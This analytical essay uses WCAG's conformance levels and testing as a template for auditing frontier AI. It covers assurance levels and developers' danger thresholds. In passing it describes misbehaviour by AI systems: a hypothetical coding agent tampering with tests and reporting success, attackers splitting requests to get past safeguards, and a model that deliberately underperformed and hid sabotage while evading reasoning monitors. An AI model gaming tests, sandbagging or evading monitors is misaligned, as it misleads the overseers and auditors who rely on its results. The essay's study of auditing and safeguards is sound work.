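# Using WCAG's Conformance Levels and Mixed Testing as a Template for Auditing Frontier AI

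## What WCAG is and what an audit of frontier AI is

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are a standard for making web pages and applications usable by people with disabilities. They are published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that develops many of the web's common standards, and are used by website owners, testers, purchasers and governments. WCAG breaks its broad aim into requirements that a tester can check one at a time, some with software and some only by human judgement. People who want independent audits of the most capable AI systems face a similar task but have much less to build on, so WCAG could serve as a template.

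### The accessibility standard

W3C's Accessibility Guidelines Working Group writes WCAG by consensus, voting only when consensus fails. The public can read and comment on its technical discussions. Under W3C's *[PROPOSED] Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* (2026), the active participants should include web developers, makers of browsers and testing tools, and people with disabilities. The charter also puts evaluating websites outside the group's remit, so others have to determine whether a given site meets the requirements.

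W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* describes the layers of the current version, 2.2. At the top are four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust content works reliably with different browsers and with aids such as screen readers, which read a page aloud. Under the principles are 13 guidelines, which state goals and can't be tested directly. The guidelines contain 86 success criteria, which are testable requirements that a page either meets or fails. Each criterion is graded A, AA or AAA, from the lowest level to the highest. W3C also documents many techniques for meeting the criteria and common ways of failing them, but developers may meet a criterion in other ways.

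Criterion 2.1.1, at level A, shows the style of WCAG's criteria. It requires that a person be able to do everything on the page from a keyboard, without having to press the keys at a particular speed. Blind people cannot see where a mouse pointer is, and many people with hand tremors find a mouse very hard to use. Speech input software and sip-and-puff devices, which a person works by breathing, imitate a keyboard, so a page that passes will usually work with those too. The only exception is for functions that depend on the path of a movement and not only on where it ends. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* gives the example of a watercolour program, where the speed and duration of a stroke change the result. A program for drawing and resizing shapes is not exempt.

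The same guidance settles several borderline cases. A search form passes even if its submit button works only with a mouse, as long as pressing Enter in the text box also sends the search. A custom button that works with Enter but not the space bar also passes, although most users would expect both to work. An operating-system feature that moves the mouse pointer with the keys does not count as keyboard access. The criterion is only one sentence long, and without such rulings two competent testers could easily reach different verdicts on the same page.

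The introduction to the International Organization for Standardization's edition of WCAG 2.2 (ISO, 2025) warns that even content at level AAA will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities. The working group tried to add criteria for them, but it ran short of time, and its members struggled to agree on whether the proposals were testable and practicable. The demand for testable requirements therefore helped leave some needs out of the criteria, especially those of people with cognitive disabilities.

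WCAG also changes slowly. The working group took on version 2.0 in its 2001 charter and published it on 11 December 2008. Version 2.1 followed on 5 June 2018 and version 2.2 on 5 October 2023, with an update on 12 December 2024. arc42's *WCAG 2.2*, a reference page for software architects, counts 61 success criteria in version 2.0. Version 2.1 added 17 and version 2.2 added nine, but W3C also removed an obsolete criterion on parsing code, so there are now 86. Apart from that removal, later versions add criteria without changing existing ones, so a page that meets 2.2 also meets 2.1 and 2.0. In September 2025, ISO published the October 2023 text unchanged as ISO/IEC 40500:2025, replacing a 2012 edition that reproduced version 2.0.

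W3C's process does not oblige anyone to follow WCAG, but the working group wrote the success criteria so that purchasers, regulators and parties to a contract could cite them. Many governments have since done so (van der Hiel, 2025, *W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2 approved as ISO/IEC international standard*), and the European standard that most organisations use for the European Accessibility Act also incorporates WCAG.

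Version 3, which W3C has had in public draft since January 2021, will cover apps and other tools as well as web content, and will replace the current grading system. W3C issued its latest draft in September 2026, and its *WCAG 3 Introduction* puts completion "a few more years" away. The proposed charter lists the last quarter of 2027 as the expected completion, yet its goal for the working group's next two-year term is only a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage at which the text can still change. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) places that stage in late 2027 and the finished standard in 2028 at the earliest. These dates may be optimistic. HTML5 Accessibility's *last week in wai 3* (2026) quotes a participant in a January 2026 meeting of the working group who would have welcomed a Candidate Recommendation within four years but did not expect one: "Most of work is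 still ahead of us." Since W3C intends to keep WCAG 2 valid for several years after version 3 is final, testers will probably be using version 2.2 into the 2030s.

### Frontier AI systems and who tests them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, together with the software around it, that performs at or near the best current level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged system can therefore drop out of the category as the best systems improve. The surrounding software matters because it determines what the model can do in practice. A model with permission to run commands on a computer poses different risks from the same model when it can only answer questions.

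Developers publish two kinds of document about the safety of these systems. A safety framework is a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, such as skill at cyberattacks, and which safeguards each one triggers. A system card is a report on a particular system, usually published at its release, that describes its properties and risks, often with test results. Outsiders must take much of both on trust. Brundage and colleagues find that frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague. System cards often leave out how the tests were run, and some mention outside testers without naming them.

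The company that built a system does most of the testing before its release. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular do the rest, and each usually has a speciality. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, as of December 2025, the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

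These outsiders work on the developers' terms. Most of them can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as any customer can. They rarely get more than a few weeks for a test, and often get only days. The contracts are confidential, and an evaluator who hopes to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Several of the people who reported these conditions work for evaluators and would gain from a larger market for audits, but they are well placed to know the facts about access and time.

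### How an audit differs from an evaluation

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Giving a model 500 programming problems and counting the correct answers is an evaluation, whoever does it. They define verification more narrowly, as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training.

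An audit may draw on both, but its purpose is to give other people grounds for relying on an organisation's claims or on its compliance with a standard. A qualified party systematically examines the organisation's records, technology and claims, and reports whether the claims are accurate or the standard is met. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor must also be independent of the developer and have deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the company as well as the model, because a stolen copy or careless use inside the company can cause harm even if the public version behaves well.

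By this definition, hardly any audits have taken place. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, although they also count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The obstacles include limited access and a lack of clear criteria to audit against. If a developer promises only that it "thought about safety", an auditor who confirms this learns little. When evaluators do test a system, the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. Threat models and scoring rules also differ between evaluators, which makes their results hard to compare.

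WCAG provides written criteria for websites and a published account of what counts as meeting them. Which parts of its method would carry over to an audit of a frontier AI system, and where would the method fail? WCAG already applies to AI in one narrow sense, since W3C lists AI web interfaces among the things it covers. A chatbot's page has to work from a keyboard like any other page. WCAG has no criterion for whether the model behind the page is safe.

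### An earlier comparison

*Safe on Paper*, a personal blog post by the accessibility practitioner pawn002, compares the two fields. It describes building Contrast Chaser, a tool for checking colour contrast that spread through federal agencies. WCAG measures contrast as a ratio between the luminance, roughly the brightness, of two colours. According to pawn002, this formula ignores the size and weight of text, so it passes some combinations that people with low vision cannot read. The post describes a newer formula, APCA, as a better model of human vision, but a team that adopted it could breach regulations that cite the old one.

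The post predicts the same course for AI. Once purchasing rules name particular benchmarks, developers will learn to pass those benchmarks, and anyone who wants to replace a bad one will have to change every rule and contract that mentions it. The remedies include expiry dates for tests, evidence that each test catches the failure it is meant to catch, and working-group seats for the people most exposed to failures.

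This is one person's experience, and the post gives no figures for how often the contrast formula goes wrong. The version history does support the complaint about revision. If W3C leaves existing criteria unchanged throughout version 2, a better contrast formula has to wait for version 3. But that stability also lets a law cite WCAG without needing an update each time the criteria change, so it would be too simple to call it a mistake. The claim that people with low vision had no structured role in revising WCAG is less convincing. The proposed charter names people with disabilities among those whose representatives should take part, though a charter is not evidence of how much influence they have. pawn002 is mainly concerned with how a standard ages, which leaves open how to grade requirements for an AI system, choose what to test or word the result.

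### A coding agent and three requirements

An invented case makes those tasks easier to follow. Imagine a standard for coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again with little supervision. Three of its requirements are these:

- R1: The agent does not tamper with tests and then report success.
- R2: The agent's safeguards withstand people who seek its help with serious cyberattacks.
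- R3: The developer has a procedure for halting a release, and follows it.

The tests in R1 are short programs that check whether other code works. An agent told to make a failing test pass can fix the code or delete the test. Software can catch much of this tampering by comparing the test files before and after the agent's work and by running an untouched copy of the tests on the finished code, and it can repeat the check thousands of times. An evaluation would end with a rate of tampering. An auditor would also compare that rate with the one the developer published and ask whether customers are using the version that was tested.

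R2 needs human experts because the attackers it concerns will adapt. Testing with a fixed list of forbidden requests reveals little about how safeguards would hold up against someone who rephrases a refused question, or who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that splitting tactic from both academic research and real misuse. They take penetration testing as the model, in which security specialists try to break into a client's systems by any route they can find. The worst failure the experts find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. If they find none, the safeguards may be strong, or the experts may have needed more time.

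R3 is about the developer, so testing the agent will not settle it. An auditor would have to read the procedure, review the minutes and messages behind past release decisions, and interview the staff who made those decisions. WCAG 2 offers no direct model for this, because its success criteria apply to web content, not to the organisation that publishes it.

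## How WCAG's three levels work and how the draft successor changes them

WCAG 2.2 has 86 success criteria, with 31 at level A, 24 at AA and 31 at AAA, according to Disability World's *WCAG 2.2 success criteria*. The levels are cumulative, so a page conforms at A if it meets the 31 level A criteria, at AA if it also meets the 24 AA criteria (55 in total), and at AAA if it meets all 86. The levels don't rank criteria by importance alone. The working group considered both how important each criterion was and how hard it would be to meet, and a reader can't tell from the level alone which factor decided it.

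### How the working group assigned the levels

In W3C's *Understanding Conformance* (2007), the working group set conditions for including a criterion at all. The problem had to affect people with disabilities more than other users, and testers had to be able to determine with high confidence whether a page met the criterion. The group then chose a level after considering a range of issues, including:

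- whether the criterion is essential, meaning that if a page fails it, even assistive technology can't make the content accessible;
- whether every website and type of content to which the criterion applies could satisfy it;
- whether the people who create content could learn to meet it in a week's training or less;
- whether it would limit the look or function of the page;
- whether users have no workaround if the page fails.

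Essentialness and workarounds concern severity, or how badly a failure affects the person using the page. The other three factors concern feasibility, or how much the criterion requires of the site's owner. W3C gives no rule for combining the five factors. Wolberger (2024), an executive at the accessibility company UserWay, pointed this out on a W3C mailing list after another participant asked how the levels were assessed. He quoted the guidance for version 2.2, which still lists the same five factors in almost the same words.

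*WCAG's A and AA distinction is mostly academic*, a blog post by Eric Eggert, an accessibility specialist who has worked with W3C, gives examples from each level. Keyboard access is at level A, even though it can take a lot of work and sometimes affects the design, because people who depend on it have very few other options. The criterion against pictures of text is at AA because replacing them with real text can change a page's appearance and be awkward with some tools, while a text alternative or character-recognition software can often let people read the text anyway. Sign language for recorded video is at AAA because recording an interpreter takes significant effort, which is probably unrealistic for a news site that changes all day, and most people who sign can also read.

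Some people who sign can't read well, so a video without an interpreter may be as useless to them as a mouse-only page is to someone who can't use a mouse. Sign language interpretation is at AAA largely because it is expensive, while other criteria have the same label because they make only a modest difference.

Negotiation within the consensus process also affected which level a criterion received. According to Eggert, if one member feels strongly that a proposed criterion is difficult enough to belong at AAA, the others can either rewrite it until that member accepts a lower level or leave it at AAA. *Conformance Conversations* (2024), a slide deck from the working group's discussions of version 3, describes the basis of WCAG 2's baseline as "User-need filtered by testability & feasibility".

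### One requirement at two strengths

Some criteria come in pairs that ask for different amounts of the same thing. Criterion 1.4.3, at AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 between ordinary text and its background. Criterion 1.4.6, at AAA, raises the minimum to 7:1. The formula is

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white gives 1.05/0.05, or 21:1, which is the maximum. The mid-grey with the colour code #767676 has a luminance of about 0.181, so on white it gives 1.05/0.231, or roughly 4.54:1. Can Access' *WCAG Levels* lists this grey as a borderline case that passes AA for ordinary text and fails AAA. The next lighter grey, #777777, comes to about 4.48:1 and fails both, although hardly anyone could see the difference. To reach AAA,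 a designer would have to darken the text to about #595959.

pawn002's complaint that WCAG ignores the size of text is true of the formula but not quite true of the criteria. Large text needs only 3:1 at AA and 4.5:1 at AAA, so the same borderline grey passes both in a headline.

In this case the difference between the levels is clear, because AAA requires more of a quantity that AA already measures. R1 in the invented standard for coding agents could work the same way, with a higher level requiring a lower rate of tampering. Most WCAG criteria have no such scale. A video either has a sign-language version or doesn't, so the working group had to use judgement to assign that criterion to a level.

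### One failed criterion defeats the level

A page has to meet its level "in full". A page that passes 54 of the 55 criteria at A and AA may therefore conform at level A or at no level, depending on which criterion it fails. If it fails the AA contrast criterion because of a single caption in #777777, it conforms at A and its owner can't claim AA. If it fails the level A criterion for keyboard access, it doesn't conform at any level, even though it passes all 24 AA criteria. A page that met the 31 level A criteria and failed every AA criterion would still conform at A, despite passing 23 fewer criteria than the page without keyboard access.

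If the owner does not repair the page, the only other option is to provide a conforming alternate version. The owner cannot exclude the faulty part from the claim, because conformance applies only to whole pages.

The rule makes sense for a barrier that stops people altogether. Someone who can't reach the "Pay" button from a keyboard gains nothing from a page that meets the other 54 criteria, and averaging the results would hide the problem. The rule makes less sense for the caption, which a reader with low vision might enlarge or skip. For the coding agent, the rule would deny a label to a developer that met R1 and R3 but whose safeguards failed R2. Few customers would object to that, but they might object if the only fault was a missing date in the records for R3.

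W3C tries to soften the rule by encouraging owners to report criteria they meet beyond their level. One of its model claims is for an AA page that meets three additional criteria. But W3C suggests machine-readable reports on individual criteria only for pages that have already reached level A. The owner of the page without keyboard access has no standard way to report that the page may be one repair away from AA.

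### Why AA became the usual target

W3C advises against requiring AAA for entire sites as a general policy, because some content cannot satisfy all the AAA criteria. Reid, Vanderheiden and Cooper (2007), writing for the working group, reported adding that advice in answer to a public comment on 11 December 2007, a year before version 2.0 became final. So the group knew before publishing the standard that many sites would be unable to meet its top level.

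Experience since then supports this. Jared, of the accessibility organisation WebAIM, could not recall one site that became fully AAA conformant in his roughly ten years of advising site owners. By his account, most could not have done so because of the kind of site they were, or would have been worse for it. He also remembered W3C's working group struggling to find real AAA sites when it was getting versions 2.0 and 2.1 approved. These are one consultant's recollections, and he notes that his organisation doesn't work on the very basic sites that might manage it. But *Accessibility Statement for WAI Website*, which covers W3C's own accessibility site, claims full conformance with version 2.1 at AA for content posted since May 2018, and only partial conformance at AAA.

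Individual AAA criteria can still be useful, and WebAIM argues that many of them bring users a measurable benefit without placing an undue burden on designers and developers. One requires link text that makes sense without the surrounding sentence, which often takes a writer only a little thought. In practice, site owners can choose which AAA criteria to meet, although AAA conformance requires meeting all of them.

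The University of California's *Electronic Accessibility* recommends AA because level A does not achieve broad accessibility in many situations and W3C itself recommends against AAA as a general policy. *WCAG 2.2 AA*, a guide from the accessibility company Level Access, says AA is the usual target because most laws and policies that refer to WCAG name it. A site owner who must meet AA has to satisfy 55 criteria and can ignore the other 31, more than a third of the standard.

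Eggert concludes that the line between A and AA is "mostly academic". A site aiming for AA must meet every criterion at both levels, so clients who use the letters to decide what to fix first are misreading them. Some criteria also become redundant. One at level A lets the owner of a recorded video provide either audio description (a spoken account of what is on the screen) or a transcript that includes the same information, but another at AA requires audio description. Eggert would merge the two levels. He would also move the AAA criteria that have become achievable into the main standard and turn the rest into optional modules, so that a site could claim, for example, "WCAG 2.5+Sign Language".

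The objection is persuasive for a site that already has to meet AA, but the two levels have been useful for phasing in a law. Ontario's accessibility law set level A as the target for 2014 and AA for 2021, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Introduction to WCAG*. A single merged level would not have given the province a ready-made halfway point. Ontario still exempted live captions and audio description at both stages, presumably because it judged feasibility differently from the working group.

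Eggert claims that the order of repairs hardly matters, except for four criteria that protect the use of the whole page. A user must be able to stop sound that plays automatically, pause moving content, and move the keyboard focus away from any part of the page, and nothing may flash in a way that could cause a seizure. A single advertisement that fails one of these criteria can make everything around it unusable or dangerous. All four are at level A, along with much less urgent criteria, so an owner cannot tell from the level which failures to repair first.

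### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The working group has been looking for a better arrangement for years. The 2024 slides describe two extremes. If every requirement were compulsory, the standard would be so expensive and unrealistic that nobody would adopt it. If none were compulsory and owners could pick from a list, a site could be called "accessible" even if no disabled person could use it. One question in the slides is whether a site should pass if its total score is high enough but its main menu doesn't work from a keyboard. According to the slides, any buffer in the scoring invites owners to game it.

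The participants agreed on a compulsory baseline that gave priority to safety, to outright blockers and to letting browsers and assistive technology adapt the content, with one or two scored levels above it. *Conformance Conversations* includes a trial sorting in which pages would have to let users change the colours, and text whose colours users can't change would need a minimum contrast. For ordinary text, a minimum contrast became an enhancement. A criterion that nearly every law now includes through AA could therefore drop out of the compulsory set. The group has not settled this, or even chosen the contrast formula for version 3.

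By March 2026 the draft had grown to 44 guidelines and 181 provisions, according to LoPresti's *WCAG 3.0 in August 2026* (2026). It still had three levels of conformance, now called Bronze, Silver and Gold, and a product had to meet one of them in full. In the accompanying explainer, W3C (2026) proposed that the lowest level require all the "core requirements", which it called somewhat comparable to WCAG 2.2 at AA. This would end the division between A and AA, much as Eggert wanted. The higher levels would draw on "supplemental requirements" and on assertions, which are dated statements that an organisation followed a given procedure. The working group had not decided whether to measure those levels by points, by percentages or by fixed sets of provisions.

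### One point of conformance and six reporting tiers

Six months later the group changed the model again. In the draft of 10 September 2026, W3C (2026) has a single point of conformance: a product conforms if it meets all the core requirements, and otherwise it does not. The levels have moved into a separate scheme for reporting progress, which depends on tags. The working group will give each core requirement one of four tags according to what a failure could do to a disabled person:

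- *Physical harm*: it can cause immediate physical harm. Flashing content that triggers seizures is the obvious candidate.
- *Risk*: it unreasonably increases financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk.
- *Barrier*: it can prevent the person from proceeding.
- *Friction*: it can hinder the person, and several such failures together can prevent the person from proceeding.

The tags determine the first three of six cumulative tiers.

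| Reporting tier | What a product must meet |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | All physical harm and risk requirements |
| 2. Foundational access | Tier 1 and all barrier requirements |
| 3. Conformance | Tier 2 and all friction requirements, which completes the core |
| 4. Bronze | Tier 3 and a number of supplemental requirements and assertions about the content |
| 5. Silver | Tier 4 with a greater number of both |
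| 6. Gold | Tier 5 and a number of assertions about the organisation |

W3C has not yet set the numbers for the top three tiers. Bronze, which in March was the lowest level of conformance, is now the first step beyond it.

W3C explains the change by distinguishing conformance, which means meeting the standard, from compliance, which means obeying a law, and reporting, which describes how far a product has got. People have often confused the three. The working group wants to define conformance narrowly and cover the other two in separate advice. Lawmakers could then decide who must meet which tier. One possibility in the draft is that regulators require organisations above a certain size to reach Silver. Buyers could use the tiers to compare products, including those that do not yet conform.

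Large sites are an older reason for wanting credit short of conformance. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) examines why checking conformance page by page is hard for large, complex sites whose content keeps changing. A site with many thousands of pages is likely to have a fault on some page on any given day, so under WCAG 2 its owner can't truthfully claim conformance for the whole site, however good the rest is.

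The tags improve on the letters because they separate severity from feasibility. All four describe consequences for the user, regardless of what a repair would cost. Feasibility instead affects which requirements are core, since those that are "disproportionately burdensome to implement" are supplemental. Sign language for recorded video could still be left out of the compulsory set because of its cost, but its exclusion would not imply that it matters less to the people who need it.

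One weakness of the model is that the working group assigns each tag by the worst harm a failure could do, although the actual harm depends on where the failure occurs. A missing text alternative is serious on an image that works as a button, but much less so on a static picture that has little to do with the page's purpose. Yet both break the same requirement, and either could keep a product out of the same tier. The group is considering whether to adjust for this. Every tier is also all-or-nothing, so a product with one barrier failure and a product with fifty would both be reported as tier 1.

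A page that blind people cannot use at all could reach tier 1, provided that it does not endanger anyone or add to their risks. A vendor could put "WCAG 3, tier 1" in a brochure, and many purchasers would take it for a modest grade of accessibility. W3C can insist that tiers 1 and 2 are only steps towards conformance, but it does not control how lawmakers and sellers use them. AA became the legal norm largely through choices made outside W3C, and tier 2 could become one the same way.

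### The scoring alternative

The working group has not committed to tiers. It is also considering a proposal to use the tags to calculate a score that would show progress towards conformance, with Bronze, Silver and Gold awards for going further. W3C has asked the public for the pros and cons of each approach.

Unlike tiers, a score would register every repair, but it would depend on how the requirements are weighted. If all count equally, a page that passes 54 of 55 criteria scores 98 per cent whether it fails on a grey caption or on keyboard access. Suppose instead that a standard has 20 barrier requirements worth ten points each and 35 friction requirements worth one point each, for a total of 235. A page that fails one friction requirement then scores 234, while a page that fails one barrier requirement scores 225, or 96 per cent, the same as a page that fails ten friction requirements.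 It is hard to imagine evidence that would establish ten friction failures, rather than five or fifty, as equal to one barrier failure.

The question about the main menu is less of a problem for this proposal than it was in 2024, because the score would only measure progress and a product would still have to meet every core requirement to conform. But its owner could still advertise 96 per cent, and a purchaser comparing two scores could not tell which product had the unusable menu. Under the tiers, that product could not get past tier 1. The draft also mentions a compromise that would keep the tiers and report counts or percentages between them. A purchaser would then know both the worst kind of failure that remained and roughly how much work was left.

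## Choosing what the levels of an AI safety standard measure

W3C's letters, tiers and proposed scores all measure how much of the standard a product meets. An AI standard needs to measure that too, but people who work on AI safety already use levels to show how confident an auditor is in a finding, or how dangerous a system is and therefore which safeguards it needs. Anyone drafting the standard for coding agents has to decide which of these three things "level 2" measures.

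### Strictness, assurance and danger

A high level means something different on each of the three scales. A high level of strictness is good, because the system has met harder requirements, while a high level of danger is cause for concern. A high level of assurance is neither, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

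A label that gave only one number could not distinguish between two coding agents with opposite profiles. The first might tamper with tests in one run out of 10,000 and refuse nearly every disguised request for help with an attack, so it ranks high for strictness. It ranks low for assurance if the auditor had only three weeks and could only send inputs and read outputs. It ranks near the top for danger if the model behind it can find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser without help. The second, an older and weaker agent, might often tamper with tests, but auditors have studied it closely for a year and it is no use to a serious attacker.

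The scales similarly moved in different directions when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Danger and strictness both rose, while one of the grounds for assurance weakened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts Astra at the company's highest level of danger for cyberattacks, the first model to reach it. The safeguards had also improved. On tests that used jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

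### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit's findings by how much confidence they deserve. An auditor at a higher level spends longer, sees more and takes less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
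| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, the training data, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
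| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and facilities, with inspections at short notice by several separate teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes, sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but is unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes are very high, it would not satisfy a sceptic who expects the company to exploit any weakness in the audit. They designed AAL-4 for that sceptic, for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

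They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI, even though such a light engagement would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

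A January 2026 estimate was that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-3 looks optimistic, because that level depends on auditors who work with a company for years and are paid by someone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, describes outside review of the company's risk reports as an experiment, for which no well-established organisations or procedures exist. Reviewers get an almost complete copy of the report and are asked for public comments within 30 days. They can judge the report's reasoning in that time, but AAL-3 would require several years of access to the models.

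Each AAL bundles time, access, independence and how much of the company the audit covers, so an audit may not match any one level. A three-week audit with full access to a model's internals, for example, would fit neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2. An audit report should therefore give the level and list where the work exceeded it or fell short.

### What existing schemes grade

The best-known levels in frontier AI measure how dangerous a model's capabilities are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry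 out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI assigns a grade in stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a threshold may be near. If the results leave doubt, experts investigate further, for instance by attacking the system or running laboratory studies. A group of senior staff weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Like WCAG testing, this process combines automated tests with human evaluation, but the final decision rests on an overall judgement by people who work for the developer.

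OpenAI took several weeks to grade Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also used two previously unknown ones. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, after judging the new safeguards sufficient.

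The framework once also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its decisions. Eggert similarly considers level A academic for a site that must meet AA. A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that the lower levels helped outsiders think about how capable different models were, even if they triggered nothing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for cyberattacks. The upper two closely match High and Critical, so OpenAI again has a level below High, though in a document for different readers.

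These two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A danger level has little meaning until the standard sets that threshold. OpenAI's levels may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

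Anthropic began with numbered AI Safety Levels and has largely given them up. At first the term covered both the models and the safeguards they required, so one number described both how dangerous a model was and how strict its safeguards had to be. In October 2024 the company limited the term to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each level's tests before building models that reached the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in cybersecurity. The current policy uses the levels only for safeguards already in place, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

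Anthropic's four remaining thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, so a coding agent that was very useful to attackers could reach OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity and have no corresponding grade at Anthropic.

Such thresholds are hard to define, as the one for automated research shows. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again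 in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November 2026 the company determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator. In it, the company based the decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The day before, the company had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the filing is about where the company's research is going and the system card is about one model. But an auditor would have to know whether a grade applied to the direction of the research or to the model, a question WCAG testers don't face because they grade only pages that already exist.

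Even for an existing model, the decision takes considerable judgement. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its earlier research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also rates the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, which is different from what a model could do without them. *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the company raised one such rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent security incidents involving its models. The rating covers hazards such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. A standard should use capability, not remaining risk, to decide which safeguards a system needs. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its system doesn't need safeguards because the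 ones it already has work well.

Neither company's danger levels show how well anyone has checked the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical post, argues that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework calls for evidence that each safeguard works, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets OpenAI decide how much evidence is enough. Specifying an AAL for each danger level would partly address this.

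Two other schemes grade something closer to what WCAG grades. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. Its version 1.0, from December 2024, has five grades from Poor to Excellent. For an Excellent grade, fewer than 0.1 per cent of a system's answers can be unacceptable, while the lower grades depend mainly on how the system compares with a set of reference models. A chatbot's middle grade can therefore change when the reference models change, even if the chatbot stays the same.

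The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, sorts its requirements into three levels. Level 1 is a baseline and level 3 is for systems that need the most protection. It is the closest of the four schemes to WCAG in structure. Its levels measure how strict the requirements are, while the danger of a system affects which level its owner should aim for.

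### Whether the strictest level can be voluntary

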